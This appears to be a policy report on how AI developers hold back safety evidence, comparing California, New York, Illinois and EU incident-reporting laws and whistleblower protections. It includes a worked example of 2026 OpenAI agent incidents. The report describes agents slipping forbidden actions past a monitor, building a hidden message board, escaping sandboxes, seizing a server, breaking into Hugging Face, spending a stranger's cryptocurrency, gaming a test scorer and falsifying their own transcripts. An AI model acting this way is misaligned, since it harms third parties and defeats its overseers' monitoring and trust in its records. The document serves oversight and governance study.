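# Reporting duties, whistleblower protection and standard disclosure formats for safety evidence at AI developers

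## How safety evidence is held back inside an AI developer

Safety evidence is material that bears on whether an AI model is dangerous: test results, incident records, risk assessments and the warnings staff write to one another. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, produce most of it because they hold the models, the logs and the computers that run the tests. (California's SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations.) Governments, customers and independent scientists mostly see what the companies choose to release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, concluded that developers have the fullest picture of what their models can do and what risks they carry.

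Three kinds of measure are meant to narrow that gap. A law can require a developer to send certain information directly to an authority. It can also forbid the developer from punishing employees who report what they have seen. A standard format for safety reports can make omissions easier to notice. How much each measure helps depends on where in the company the evidence is held back, and why.

### The path of one finding

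Suppose a researcher is testing an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself. A second program, the monitor, reads the agent's actions and flags suspicious ones. The agent splits a forbidden action into harmless-looking steps, and the monitor misses it in 12 of 50 runs. The researcher tells the team lead, who asks whether the test was sound and whether the result holds for the version the company plans to release. If the answers satisfy the lead, the result goes into a report for a safety committee, which advises the chief executive. Lawyers then consider what the company must or may disclose, communications staff consider how it will read, and an auditor or regulator receives what remains.

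Internal gating is the control that managers, lawyers and compliance staff have over whether, when and in what form safety evidence leaves the company.

Two companies have published their formal steps for escalating such findings. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the monitor finding would fall under "Undermining Safeguards", a research category for models that deceive, collude with the models overseeing them or sabotage safeguards. Results from such categories go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group makes recommendations to the chief executive or a delegate, who makes the decision, appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group's involvement. A board committee can demand reports and the board can reverse a decision, but directors have to know that there is something to ask about.

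Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out a similar sequence for its periodic risk reports. Internal experts draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) approve it. The report and the internal criticism then go to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. These two bodies must approve the report only if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway. At least 200 employees also receive the final report without redactions, so they could notice if the public version were misleading.

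*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The policies often left unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero (Anthropic scored 75%). The study graded documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down.

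### Where the evidence is lost

The monitor finding can fail to arrive in five ways, and the earliest is that nobody runs the test. Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues examined scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that were not already on a list. Such a search can reveal new problems. In March 2026, METR, an outside evaluator (an organisation independent of the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety practices), sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the company's system for monitoring its own agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that this exposed several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not have disclosed them earlier, because the evidence did not yet exist.

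Sometimes a researcher runs a test but does not write it down, because the fix looks easy and the next job is waiting. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI research and governance, attributes the scarcity of published negative results to the time it takes to write them up, the few citations they earn and funders who prefer good news. Inside a company the time probably matters most, although a firm that expects lawsuits also has some reason to discuss results rather than write them down. Missing results can lead to a danger being overstated as well as hidden. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, points out that researchers like to publish new and successful attacks, while failed attacks and failed replications tend to go unpublished.

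A written result may still get no further than the team lead, who takes it for a quirk of the test or is close to a launch deadline. Senior managers then really don't know about it. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, describe senior managers and directors as partly outsiders, who know much less than the people applying the safety policy. They cite evidence that employees sometimes tell a visiting reviewer about problems they had not raised with upper management, but warn that employees may also censor themselves in front of the reviewer. Unclear ownership makes the problem worse. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided its catastrophic-risk work among existing teams. OpenAI disputed this and told TNW (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) that the team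 still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement who all report to the head of safety. A result about evading monitors fits none of those three areas neatly, so someone has to decide who is responsible for it.

Developers can also soften results. "The monitor missed 12 of 50 attempts" may become "the monitor caught most attempts", which is true but leaves out the number of misses. Or a team may try five versions of a test and report only the one that went best. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that outsiders can rarely determine from public information the exact conditions of a test, or whether the developer toned down or withheld bad results.

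Finally, the evidence can come late. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. When an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, the company allows itself 30 days for a separate analysis. The 30 days start only once Anthropic itself determines that the risks are greater, so it can take a long time to decide without missing the deadline. OpenAI seems to have delayed much longer. Nolan (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the company's agents hijacked a German wiki site, and that OpenAI reportedly knew for months but disclosed nothing until independent researchers revealed the incident. OpenAI has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing such events.

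### What an outsider can check

A regulator who reads that the monitor "caught most attempts" cannot learn about the 12 failures from that sentence. That requires externally verifiable evidence, which an outsider could check by rerunning the test or inspecting logs and records. Published results can fall well short of this. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that developers of closed models may publish internal evaluations that outside researchers cannot examine.

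*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes three levels of disclosure. At the lowest, a developer says only whether a safeguard exists. At the next, it gives details of the method, which let an evaluator interpret a result and see its limits. At the highest, it shares full transcripts of its internal tests, which help an evaluator confirm the reported figures or find a faulty method. Companies hesitate to share transcripts out of a reasonable concern that transcripts of dangerous-capability tests may themselves contain dangerous instructions.

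Outside investigators may lack direct access to evidence even when they work on site. METR and Redwood Research, another outside group, spent six days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not question the model involved or access the relevant infrastructure data directly.

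### Why companies review, and why the review is unreliable

Some review before release is justified. The monitor in the imagined test may have been misconfigured, and a false alarm wastes the regulator's time and makes the next alarm less credible. Logs can contain the names of users and staff. Disclosure could also reveal valuable training methods to competitors or show attackers exactly how to evade a monitor. Anthropic gives four grounds for redacting parts of a risk report (legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy) and says the list is not complete. It undertakes to disclose that each redaction exists, usually with a short reason. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more scrutiny than companies now accept, agree that many details should stay confidential.

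The reviewers who apply these grounds work for the company whose launch date, legal exposure and reputation depend on the result, and the grounds can be interpreted broadly. A description of how the agent beat the monitor is a trade secret, a hazard and an embarrassment. Whoever removes it can cite trade secrecy or the hazard in good faith, and outsiders cannot tell whether embarrassment played a part. Even people doing their jobs properly can hold evidence back. For example, a lawyer whose job is to limit liability will usually advise disclosing less.

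Some companies in other industries have held accurate findings about their own products for many years while arguing the opposite in public. Bommasani and colleagues recount that tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm of smoking while the companies publicly encouraged doubt about it, and that ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. Because these cases are notorious, they are little evidence of how often companies behave this way, or of whether any AI developer does.

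To keep developers from removing findings merely because they are unfavourable, Charnock and colleagues propose that outside evaluators working inside a company keep editorial control of their assessments, while the developer has only a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would also state whether a redaction matters to the conclusions. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers judge the company's redactions similarly. But the policy requires this review only when the company's trust asks for one, or when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research.

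### Three remedies and the losses they reach

A direct reporting requirement is a legal duty to send specified information to an authority, whether or not anyone inside the company approves. It addresses delay, because the law can set a deadline, and it prevents executives from lawfully withholding a finding they would rather keep private. It covers a finding that a team lead keeps quiet only if the law treats the lead's knowledge as the company's. It does less to prevent the company from softening findings, because the company still writes the report. It also cannot reveal the results of tests that were never run, and a duty that covers only known results gives developers a mild reason not to test unless the law also requires testing.

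A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids the employer to dismiss, demote, threaten or otherwise retaliate against the person who made it. Such a report can reveal findings that stalled with a manager or were softened, since someone who saw "12 of 50" can contradict a claim of "most". An employee can also report that the company skipped a test or never recorded its result, though a recollection is weaker evidence than a log. All such reporting depends on the employee's willingness to speak. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) draw on whistleblower cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020, and conclude that programmes work better when they offer money, protection, anonymity and advice, and have enough staff. Because everyone in the 30 cases came forward, the cases cannot show how many others kept silent. An OpenAI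 employee deciding whether to report would have in mind the exit agreements that restrained departing staff from criticising the company until 2024, and the company's dismissal in autumn 2026 of three researchers whom it accused of mishandling confidential information.

The third remedy is a standard disclosure format, a fixed set of fields and rules for reporting safety evidence. If the form requires the model version, the number of runs, the number of failures and the date on which someone first saw the problem, a developer can no longer write "most attempts" in place of a count. An empty field shows that a test did not happen or that nobody recorded it, and the dates reveal delays. However, readers cannot tell from the form alone whether an entry is true, and it has no field for a danger that its designers did not foresee. It will also omit any result that a team lead has not passed on,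 because the person filling it in does not know about that result.

### What a second route adds

A small calculation shows why a route around the internal gates might be worth having, and when it is not. The numbers are invented. Suppose the monitor finding needs four sign-offs, from the team lead, the safety committee, the lawyers and the communications staff, and each lets it through with probability 0.8. The chance that it passes all four is

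0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

No single gate looks like much of an obstacle, yet together they stop almost six findings in ten. Now add a direct route to the authority, which somebody uses for 30% of findings regardless of what happens at the gates. The authority misses a finding only if both routes fail, so the chance that it arrives is

1 − (1 − 0.41) × (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.59.

The direct route adds about 18 percentage points, bringing the total to 59%. Improving each gate from 0.8 to 0.9 would do slightly better, at 66%, so work on internal procedures is still worthwhile. But the company controls the gates and can let them weaken again. Both figures assume that the finding has been written down. If the company runs and records only 70% of the tests that would reveal a problem, the 59% falls to 41%, so the direct route only makes up for the missing tests.

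The weakest assumption is "regardless of what happens at the gates". Suppose that half of all findings are routine and half are embarrassing. Routine findings pass the four gates 72% of the time, and staff send 55% of them by the direct route. For embarrassing findings, the figures are 10% and 5%. The averages are still 41% and 30%, but only 51% of findings now arrive, and the gain from the direct route shrinks from 18 points to 10. Most of that gain is in routine findings, whose chance of arriving rises from 72% to 87%. For embarrassing findings, it rises from 10% to between 14% and 15%.

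The gain from the direct route shrinks because the same cause blocks both routes. A researcher who fears for their career neither presses the team lead nor writes to the regulator, and a secrecy rule that confines a result to six people also limits who could report it to those six. In the extreme case, the direct route carries only findings that would have got out anyway, so it adds nothing. If staff instead used it only after the company had turned a finding down, the same 30% would raise the total to 71%. It would therefore help an office that receives such reports to ask each person whether the company had already turned the finding down, since the office cannot tell from the number of reports alone which situation applies.

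## Writing a company's duty to report to the authorities

A duty to report removes a company's choice about whether to disclose only in the cases its wording covers. Its drafters must decide which companies it binds, what triggers it, when the deadline starts to run, who receives the report, what the report must contain, and what happens if it is false or never arrives. Three American states and the European Union have made these choices in law. The state laws share most of their wording but differ in a few important phrases.

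California was first, with SB 53, which became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces the text. New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 and then rewrote it. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the final text. Illinois followed with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The state's governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

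The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary Code of Practice sets fixed deadlines for these reports. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies the Code covers. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

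| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 |
| Training computation | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations, with exceptions |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm |
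| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | European AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Which companies must report

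The state laws require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but they set fines for failing to report only for "large" developers. SB 53 counts a developer as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, and New York and Illinois copied this rule. A start-up with $200 million in revenue that has trained a big enough model must therefore report a critical safety incident, but none of the three acts sets a fine if it fails to do so.

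A company that only runs someone else's model has no duty under these laws, even though it may be the first to see the model misbehave. The EU Code deals with this indirectly, as its signatories commit to telling such companies and ordinary users how to report incidents to the developer.

Europe's computing threshold is ten times lower. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it. But the Act's definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so the European duty may not cover an incident with an unreleased model inside a laboratory. The state laws do cover internal use, and their reporting forms must record whether the incident arose from internal use.

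### What counts as an incident

All three state laws rest on the same category, the critical safety incident. It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
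- A model deceives its developer in order to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

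The monitor finding from the previous section, in which an agent slipped a forbidden action past its monitor in 12 of 50 runs, does not fit any of the four because it came from a test designed to provoke the behaviour. If the same agent did this during ordinary work on the company's servers, the company would have to judge whether splitting the action into harmless-looking steps was deception or just a clumsy way of working, and whether the episode showed that a catastrophe had become materially more likely. An honest engineer could answer no to the second question after almost any single event, because one evaded monitor rarely changes the odds of 50 deaths measurably.

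The 24-hour rule has a gap that its drafters may not have intended. It applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so there has to be a critical safety incident first. If a developer learns that thieves have copied its weights and plan to use them in an attack next week, nobody has yet been hurt. On the plain wording, neither the 24-hour duty nor the longer one has begun. (SB 53 uses a wider definition in its chapter on employees, where theft of weights that damages property is enough.)

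Under the EU Code, a company would have to report the same theft within five days, as a serious cybersecurity breach. Kodama and Chen list the other deadlines: two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A single death is enough to require a report, so a company does not have to estimate whether 50 people might have died. It still has to decide what is "serious" and whether its model was involved in the harm.

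### Harm, or evidence of danger

California and New York both considered broader reporting triggers and then narrowed them. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for its hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the amendments made to meet opponents' concerns, including one that limited several categories of critical safety incident to events that actually cause harm. New York's first version covered both known critical harm and incidents that showed an increased risk of it, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. The final version replaced this with California's four categories.

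Harm has clear advantages as a trigger for reporting. Injuries and deaths are hard to dispute, outsiders can often confirm them, and an office that receives a handful of reports a year can read each one closely. But where the danger is that dozens of people could die, a report triggered by their deaths comes too late to prevent them. The authority will probably have heard about the deaths anyway, but without the report it won't know that a model was involved or what warnings came before.

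A trigger based on evidence of danger could provide those warnings, but it would also cause more false alarms and require more judgement. If the law requires a report whenever risk has "materially increased", the company decides what is material and so keeps the discretion that the duty was meant to remove.

A law could list observable events that companies must report. The list could include any unauthorised copying of weights, any occasion outside testing when an agent disabled or evaded its monitor, and any entry by an agent into another organisation's systems without permission. Staff would still have to notice these events, but they would not have to estimate the odds of a catastrophe. Many of the reports would be trivial, so the law could set faster deadlines for more severe events and let companies report minor ones in a monthly list.

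The state laws do have one channel for reporting evidence of risk when no harm has occurred. Large developers must send the authority a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The 12 failures in 50 could reach California this way if the company treats the test as part of such an assessment and includes the number in the summary, which it writes itself. SB 53 also lets the developer choose another "reasonable" schedule by telling the state in writing, whereas New York and Illinois require the agency to agree.

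### When the clock starts

SB 53 gives a company 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it, but does not define "discovering". Suppose an engineer sees a strange alert on 1 March, and the safety committee classifies the event as a critical safety incident on 29 March. The report is due on 16 March if discovery means seeing the alert, or on 13 April if it means the committee's decision.

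In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough facts to establish a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so delaying the committee's meeting does not extend the deadline. In this example, the developer probably reaches that point on 8 March, which makes the report due on 11 March.

New York's act contains the same phrase but also allows the 72 hours to run from a "determination" that an incident has occurred. The act joins the two with "or" and does not specify that the earlier date governs, so a company could argue that it complied by reporting on 1 April, three days after its committee decided. A court might well reject that argument because it would make the reasonable-belief wording pointless. Illinois avoided the dispute by leaving out the alternative.

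None of the three acts specifies whose knowledge counts as the company's. Courts often attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, so if a team lead learns of a finding and doesn't pass it on, the reporting deadline may start running without any executive knowing. The company would then be in breach without having decided not to report. That risk gives it a useful reason to build a fast internal route for alerts, but a clause naming the staff whose knowledge counts would give it the same reason with less litigation.

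### Who receives the report, and what is in it

California requires developers to report to its emergency-management office, but only the Attorney General can sue over a missing or false report. New York divides these roles similarly, and its receiving office must consider passing reports on to the Attorney General. Illinois requires developers to report to both the receiving office and the Attorney General at once, so the Attorney General does not depend on another agency to forward reports. All three laws exempt the reports from public-records requests.

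SB 53 requires little detail in an incident report. The form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. It does not have to include the date of discovery, so the state cannot tell from the report whether the company met a deadline that runs from discovery. The required contents also omit the model version, the number of attempts and any logs, so the report need not contain anything that an outsider could check. A developer that learns more later "may" amend its report but is not required to.

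The EU Code requires much more. Signatories must analyse the root cause, describe the chain of events, and set out the corrective measures they have taken or recommend. They must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The short deadlines are workable partly because the first report can be incomplete.

New York could move in this direction without new legislation, since its office can consider additional reporting requirements by rule, including for information gathered after an incident. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, lists one of California's remaining tasks as making sure that government receives enough information about serious incidents.

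Article 91 of the AI Act also lets the European Commission demand documents and information from a provider even if no incident has occurred. In guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote, the Commission warns companies outside the Code that they may receive more of these requests, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. SB 53 gives California's emergency office no comparable power. An official with such a power who read that a monitor "caught most attempts" could ask for the test results. The official would still need some reason to ask about that monitor, so a power to demand documents is most useful alongside reports, including those from employees.

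### False and missing reports

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. New York and Illinois have the same rule. The rule does not apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. California added this exception while amending its bill.

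The rule leaves companies a lot of room to be selective. For example, "the monitor caught most attempts" is true if the monitor caught 38 of 50. To win a case, the Attorney General would have to show that leaving out the 12 misses was misleading and material, and that the company's choice of words was unreasonable or in bad faith. The rule is better suited to outright lies, such as a claim that the company ran a test when it did not. A company does not break the rule by staying silent, unless another clause requires it to produce a document.

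The maximum fines differ widely. California's amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU maximum of 3% would be $600 million. If reporting an incident would delay a launch and cost $20 million, a $1 million fine would not make reporting cheaper than staying silent, even if the company were certain to be caught. Publicity, lawsuits and the loss of government customers may matter more to the company than the fine.

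Someone also has to notice when a report is missing. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the audit covers the section of the act on safety frameworks and transparency reports, and the duty to report incidents is in a different section. The auditor will examine the company's process for identifying incidents, because the framework has to describe one. The act does not explicitly require the auditor to compare the incident log with the reports the state received, though one added sentence would do so.

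### The proposals in Congress

A federal law could replace much of this. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft for comment (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, developers would report critical safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports too.

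The draft keeps California's longer deadline but raises the maximum fine to $1 million a day. A developer that hid an incident for 60 days could face $60 million in fines if they accrued daily. The draft would also override state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models for three years, probably including the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois.

In July the two representatives and four colleagues introduced a separate bill on frontier models, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive incident reports and write the detailed rules. An official who can make rules can correct a bad definition faster than Congress can. A narrower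 bill from June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would require certain developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce.

Anthropic circulated a draft bill with a different approach in autumn 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays Politico's account of the confidential draft. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess a developer and its models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The listed risks involve biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' controls.

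This duty has the advantages that it applies before anyone is hurt and that the person who must report does not work for the developer. But the monitor finding would hardly count as an imminent risk, and the 72 hours start only when the assessment is complete, so a developer can delay the report by supplying data slowly. The evaluators' independence is also doubtful, because the developer may pay them as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

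Like the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft would override the three state laws on frontier AI. Hashim nonetheless considers its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment better than the act's. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the wording on state laws.

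### Do reporting duties discourage companies from looking?

A duty to report safety problems gives a company a reason to avoid finding or recording them. It can skip a test, switch off some of its logging, or discuss a problem by telephone rather than in writing. The laws are too new for anyone to have measured this effect at AI developers, but a simple model shows when it should appear.

Suppose a test costs C and is worth B to the company in better safeguards and fewer failures. With probability p it reveals something reportable, and a report costs the company R in delay, scrutiny and lawsuits. The company runs the test if

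B > C + p × R.

Suppose a test costs $100,000, is worth $300,000 to the company and has a 2% chance of revealing something reportable. If a report would cost the company $5 million, the expected total cost of the test is $200,000 and the company runs it. If a report would cost $20 million, the expected total cost is $500,000 and the company does not run it. The expected cost rises with the chance of a reportable finding, so the duty most strongly discourages the tests that are most likely to find something.

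The objection is weaker against the state laws than it first seems, because they do not count misbehaviour in a test designed to provoke it as an incident. A developer can therefore run the monitor test repeatedly without triggering the incident duty. The danger is in the monitoring of real use, because a company that keeps few records of what its agents do on its own servers will discover few incidents. Even under Illinois's reasonable-belief rule, the reporting period cannot start if nobody has learned the facts.

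Lawmakers can respond by requiring companies to look for risks. The EU Code does this through commitments to evaluate models and bring in qualified outside evaluators. The state laws are looser, requiring a large developer to publish a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. The developer can be fined for not following its framework, but because it writes the framework itself, it can comply fully while committing to little.

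Rules on keeping records would help too, but those in the state laws are narrow. SB 53 requires developers to keep material redacted from their published documents for five years. It has no rule on logs of tests or of agents at work, so a developer could delete these after 30 days without breaching the act. The EU Code is better because signatories must keep incident documentation for at least five years, but this covers only events that the company has already recognised as incidents. A fixed retention period for all agent logs would close the gap, though it would require more storage and somewhat reduce privacy.

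The remaining response is to lower R by making reporting less damaging to the company. Confidentiality partly does this. New York and Illinois also give private individuals no right to sue over violations of their acts, and New York preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, read this as the governor's attempt to soften the liability that comes with reporting. But none of the three acts prevents an injured person from using a report as evidence of fault in an ordinary lawsuit. US medical device rules go a little further by providing that a manufacturer's report is not necessarily an admission that its device caused the event.

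Stronger legal protection for reports would need limits, or companies would report damaging facts to keep them out of court. The protection could cover the report itself but not the underlying logs, so injured people would lose a convenient summary but could still use the logs as evidence. It could also lapse if the report was late or false.

Together, these replies answer the objection to a well-designed duty, but SB 53 adopts only weak versions of them. From January 2027, California's emergency office must publish yearly totals of the incidents it has reviewed. A low total could mean that little went wrong or that companies were not looking for problems, and readers will not be able to tell which from the totals alone.

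## Worked example: OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where companies and researchers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI announced its part in the break-in a day after linking its agents to it. But in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, some OpenAI staff had seen agents getting around their restrictions. The public did not learn this until the end of August.

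### What OpenAI knew, and when

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and barred many of the agents from using the internet or contacting one another. They could still install software from an internal server. On 12 May an agent stuck on a training task left a note on that server asking other agents for a missing file. The notes grew into a message board, and by 26 May agents had found a way to reach the internet through the server. Around then an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and also saw some cases of forbidden internet access.

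On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and found that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the wider network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the server, and the next day responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July incident did not know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered, although responders had identified it eight days earlier.

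The agents were online again by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert about agents inside OpenAI's research systems led its staff to a store of Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July the two companies compared findings and linked the cases. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, gives a different account, in which OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

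OpenAI's first announcement left out the May sighting, the June alert and the takeover of the server. The takeover became public in a conference talk, which Axios covered on 6 August in *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The May sighting appeared in the technical report and in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), where the company concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

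### What the outside investigators could examine

The evaluator METR published its own findings on 26 August 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research worked from more than 70,000 messages and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how their test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

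The investigation could not establish when OpenAI learned of the incidents, because OpenAI limited it to events between 26 June and 13 July and excluded the company's own response and the later intrusion into its research systems. OpenAI is therefore the only source for when its staff noticed the incidents. OpenAI could also redact anything not already public, except the general terms of the work. METR states that, except where noted in its report, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

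METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It admits that it considered whether developers would invite investigators again when making some judgement calls in drafting. This is a weakness in an arrangement that depends on the developer's goodwill, although OpenAI twice extended the visit when the investigators pointed to gaps in their data.

In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had successfully falsified part of the record of what they did. The falsifications were small, but an inspector who reads only the transcript would miss them. A record-keeping rule would therefore have to cover a second log that the agents cannot alter.

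### The incidents that came out later

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). These were the first reports under a disclosure framework that OpenAI had adopted voluntarily (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October the company's disclosure page listed 19 incidents. Most dated from May or June, but OpenAI found or disclosed them months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

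OpenAI added four cases that week, all from June. It had learned of three of them only in August or September. In one case, an agent bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, an agent used a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet to pay for something.

| What happened | When OpenAI staff knew | When the public knew | Who made it public |
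|---|---|---|---|
| Agents used the internet without permission, May | Late May | Staff sighting: 26 August | OpenAI, voluntarily |
| Agents took over the software server, from 26 June | 5 July | By 6 August | OpenAI, voluntarily |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| An agent spent a stranger's cryptocurrency, 26 June | September | Mid-October | OpenAI, voluntarily |
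| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | Various dates | 16 November | California's Attorney General |

OpenAI took between 67 and 96 days to discover the cryptocurrency case, then roughly two to six weeks to publish it. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the second period. Such a deadline would have mattered more for the hijacked German wiki site, which OpenAI reportedly knew about for months.

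None of these facts reached the public through a mandatory incident report. SB 53 keeps such reports confidential, so OpenAI may have filed some that only officials have seen. The figure of more than 80 came from the state's investigation. The press mostly relayed what OpenAI, Hugging Face and the state had released, although reporters drew attention to the delays.

### Was the break-in reportable in California?

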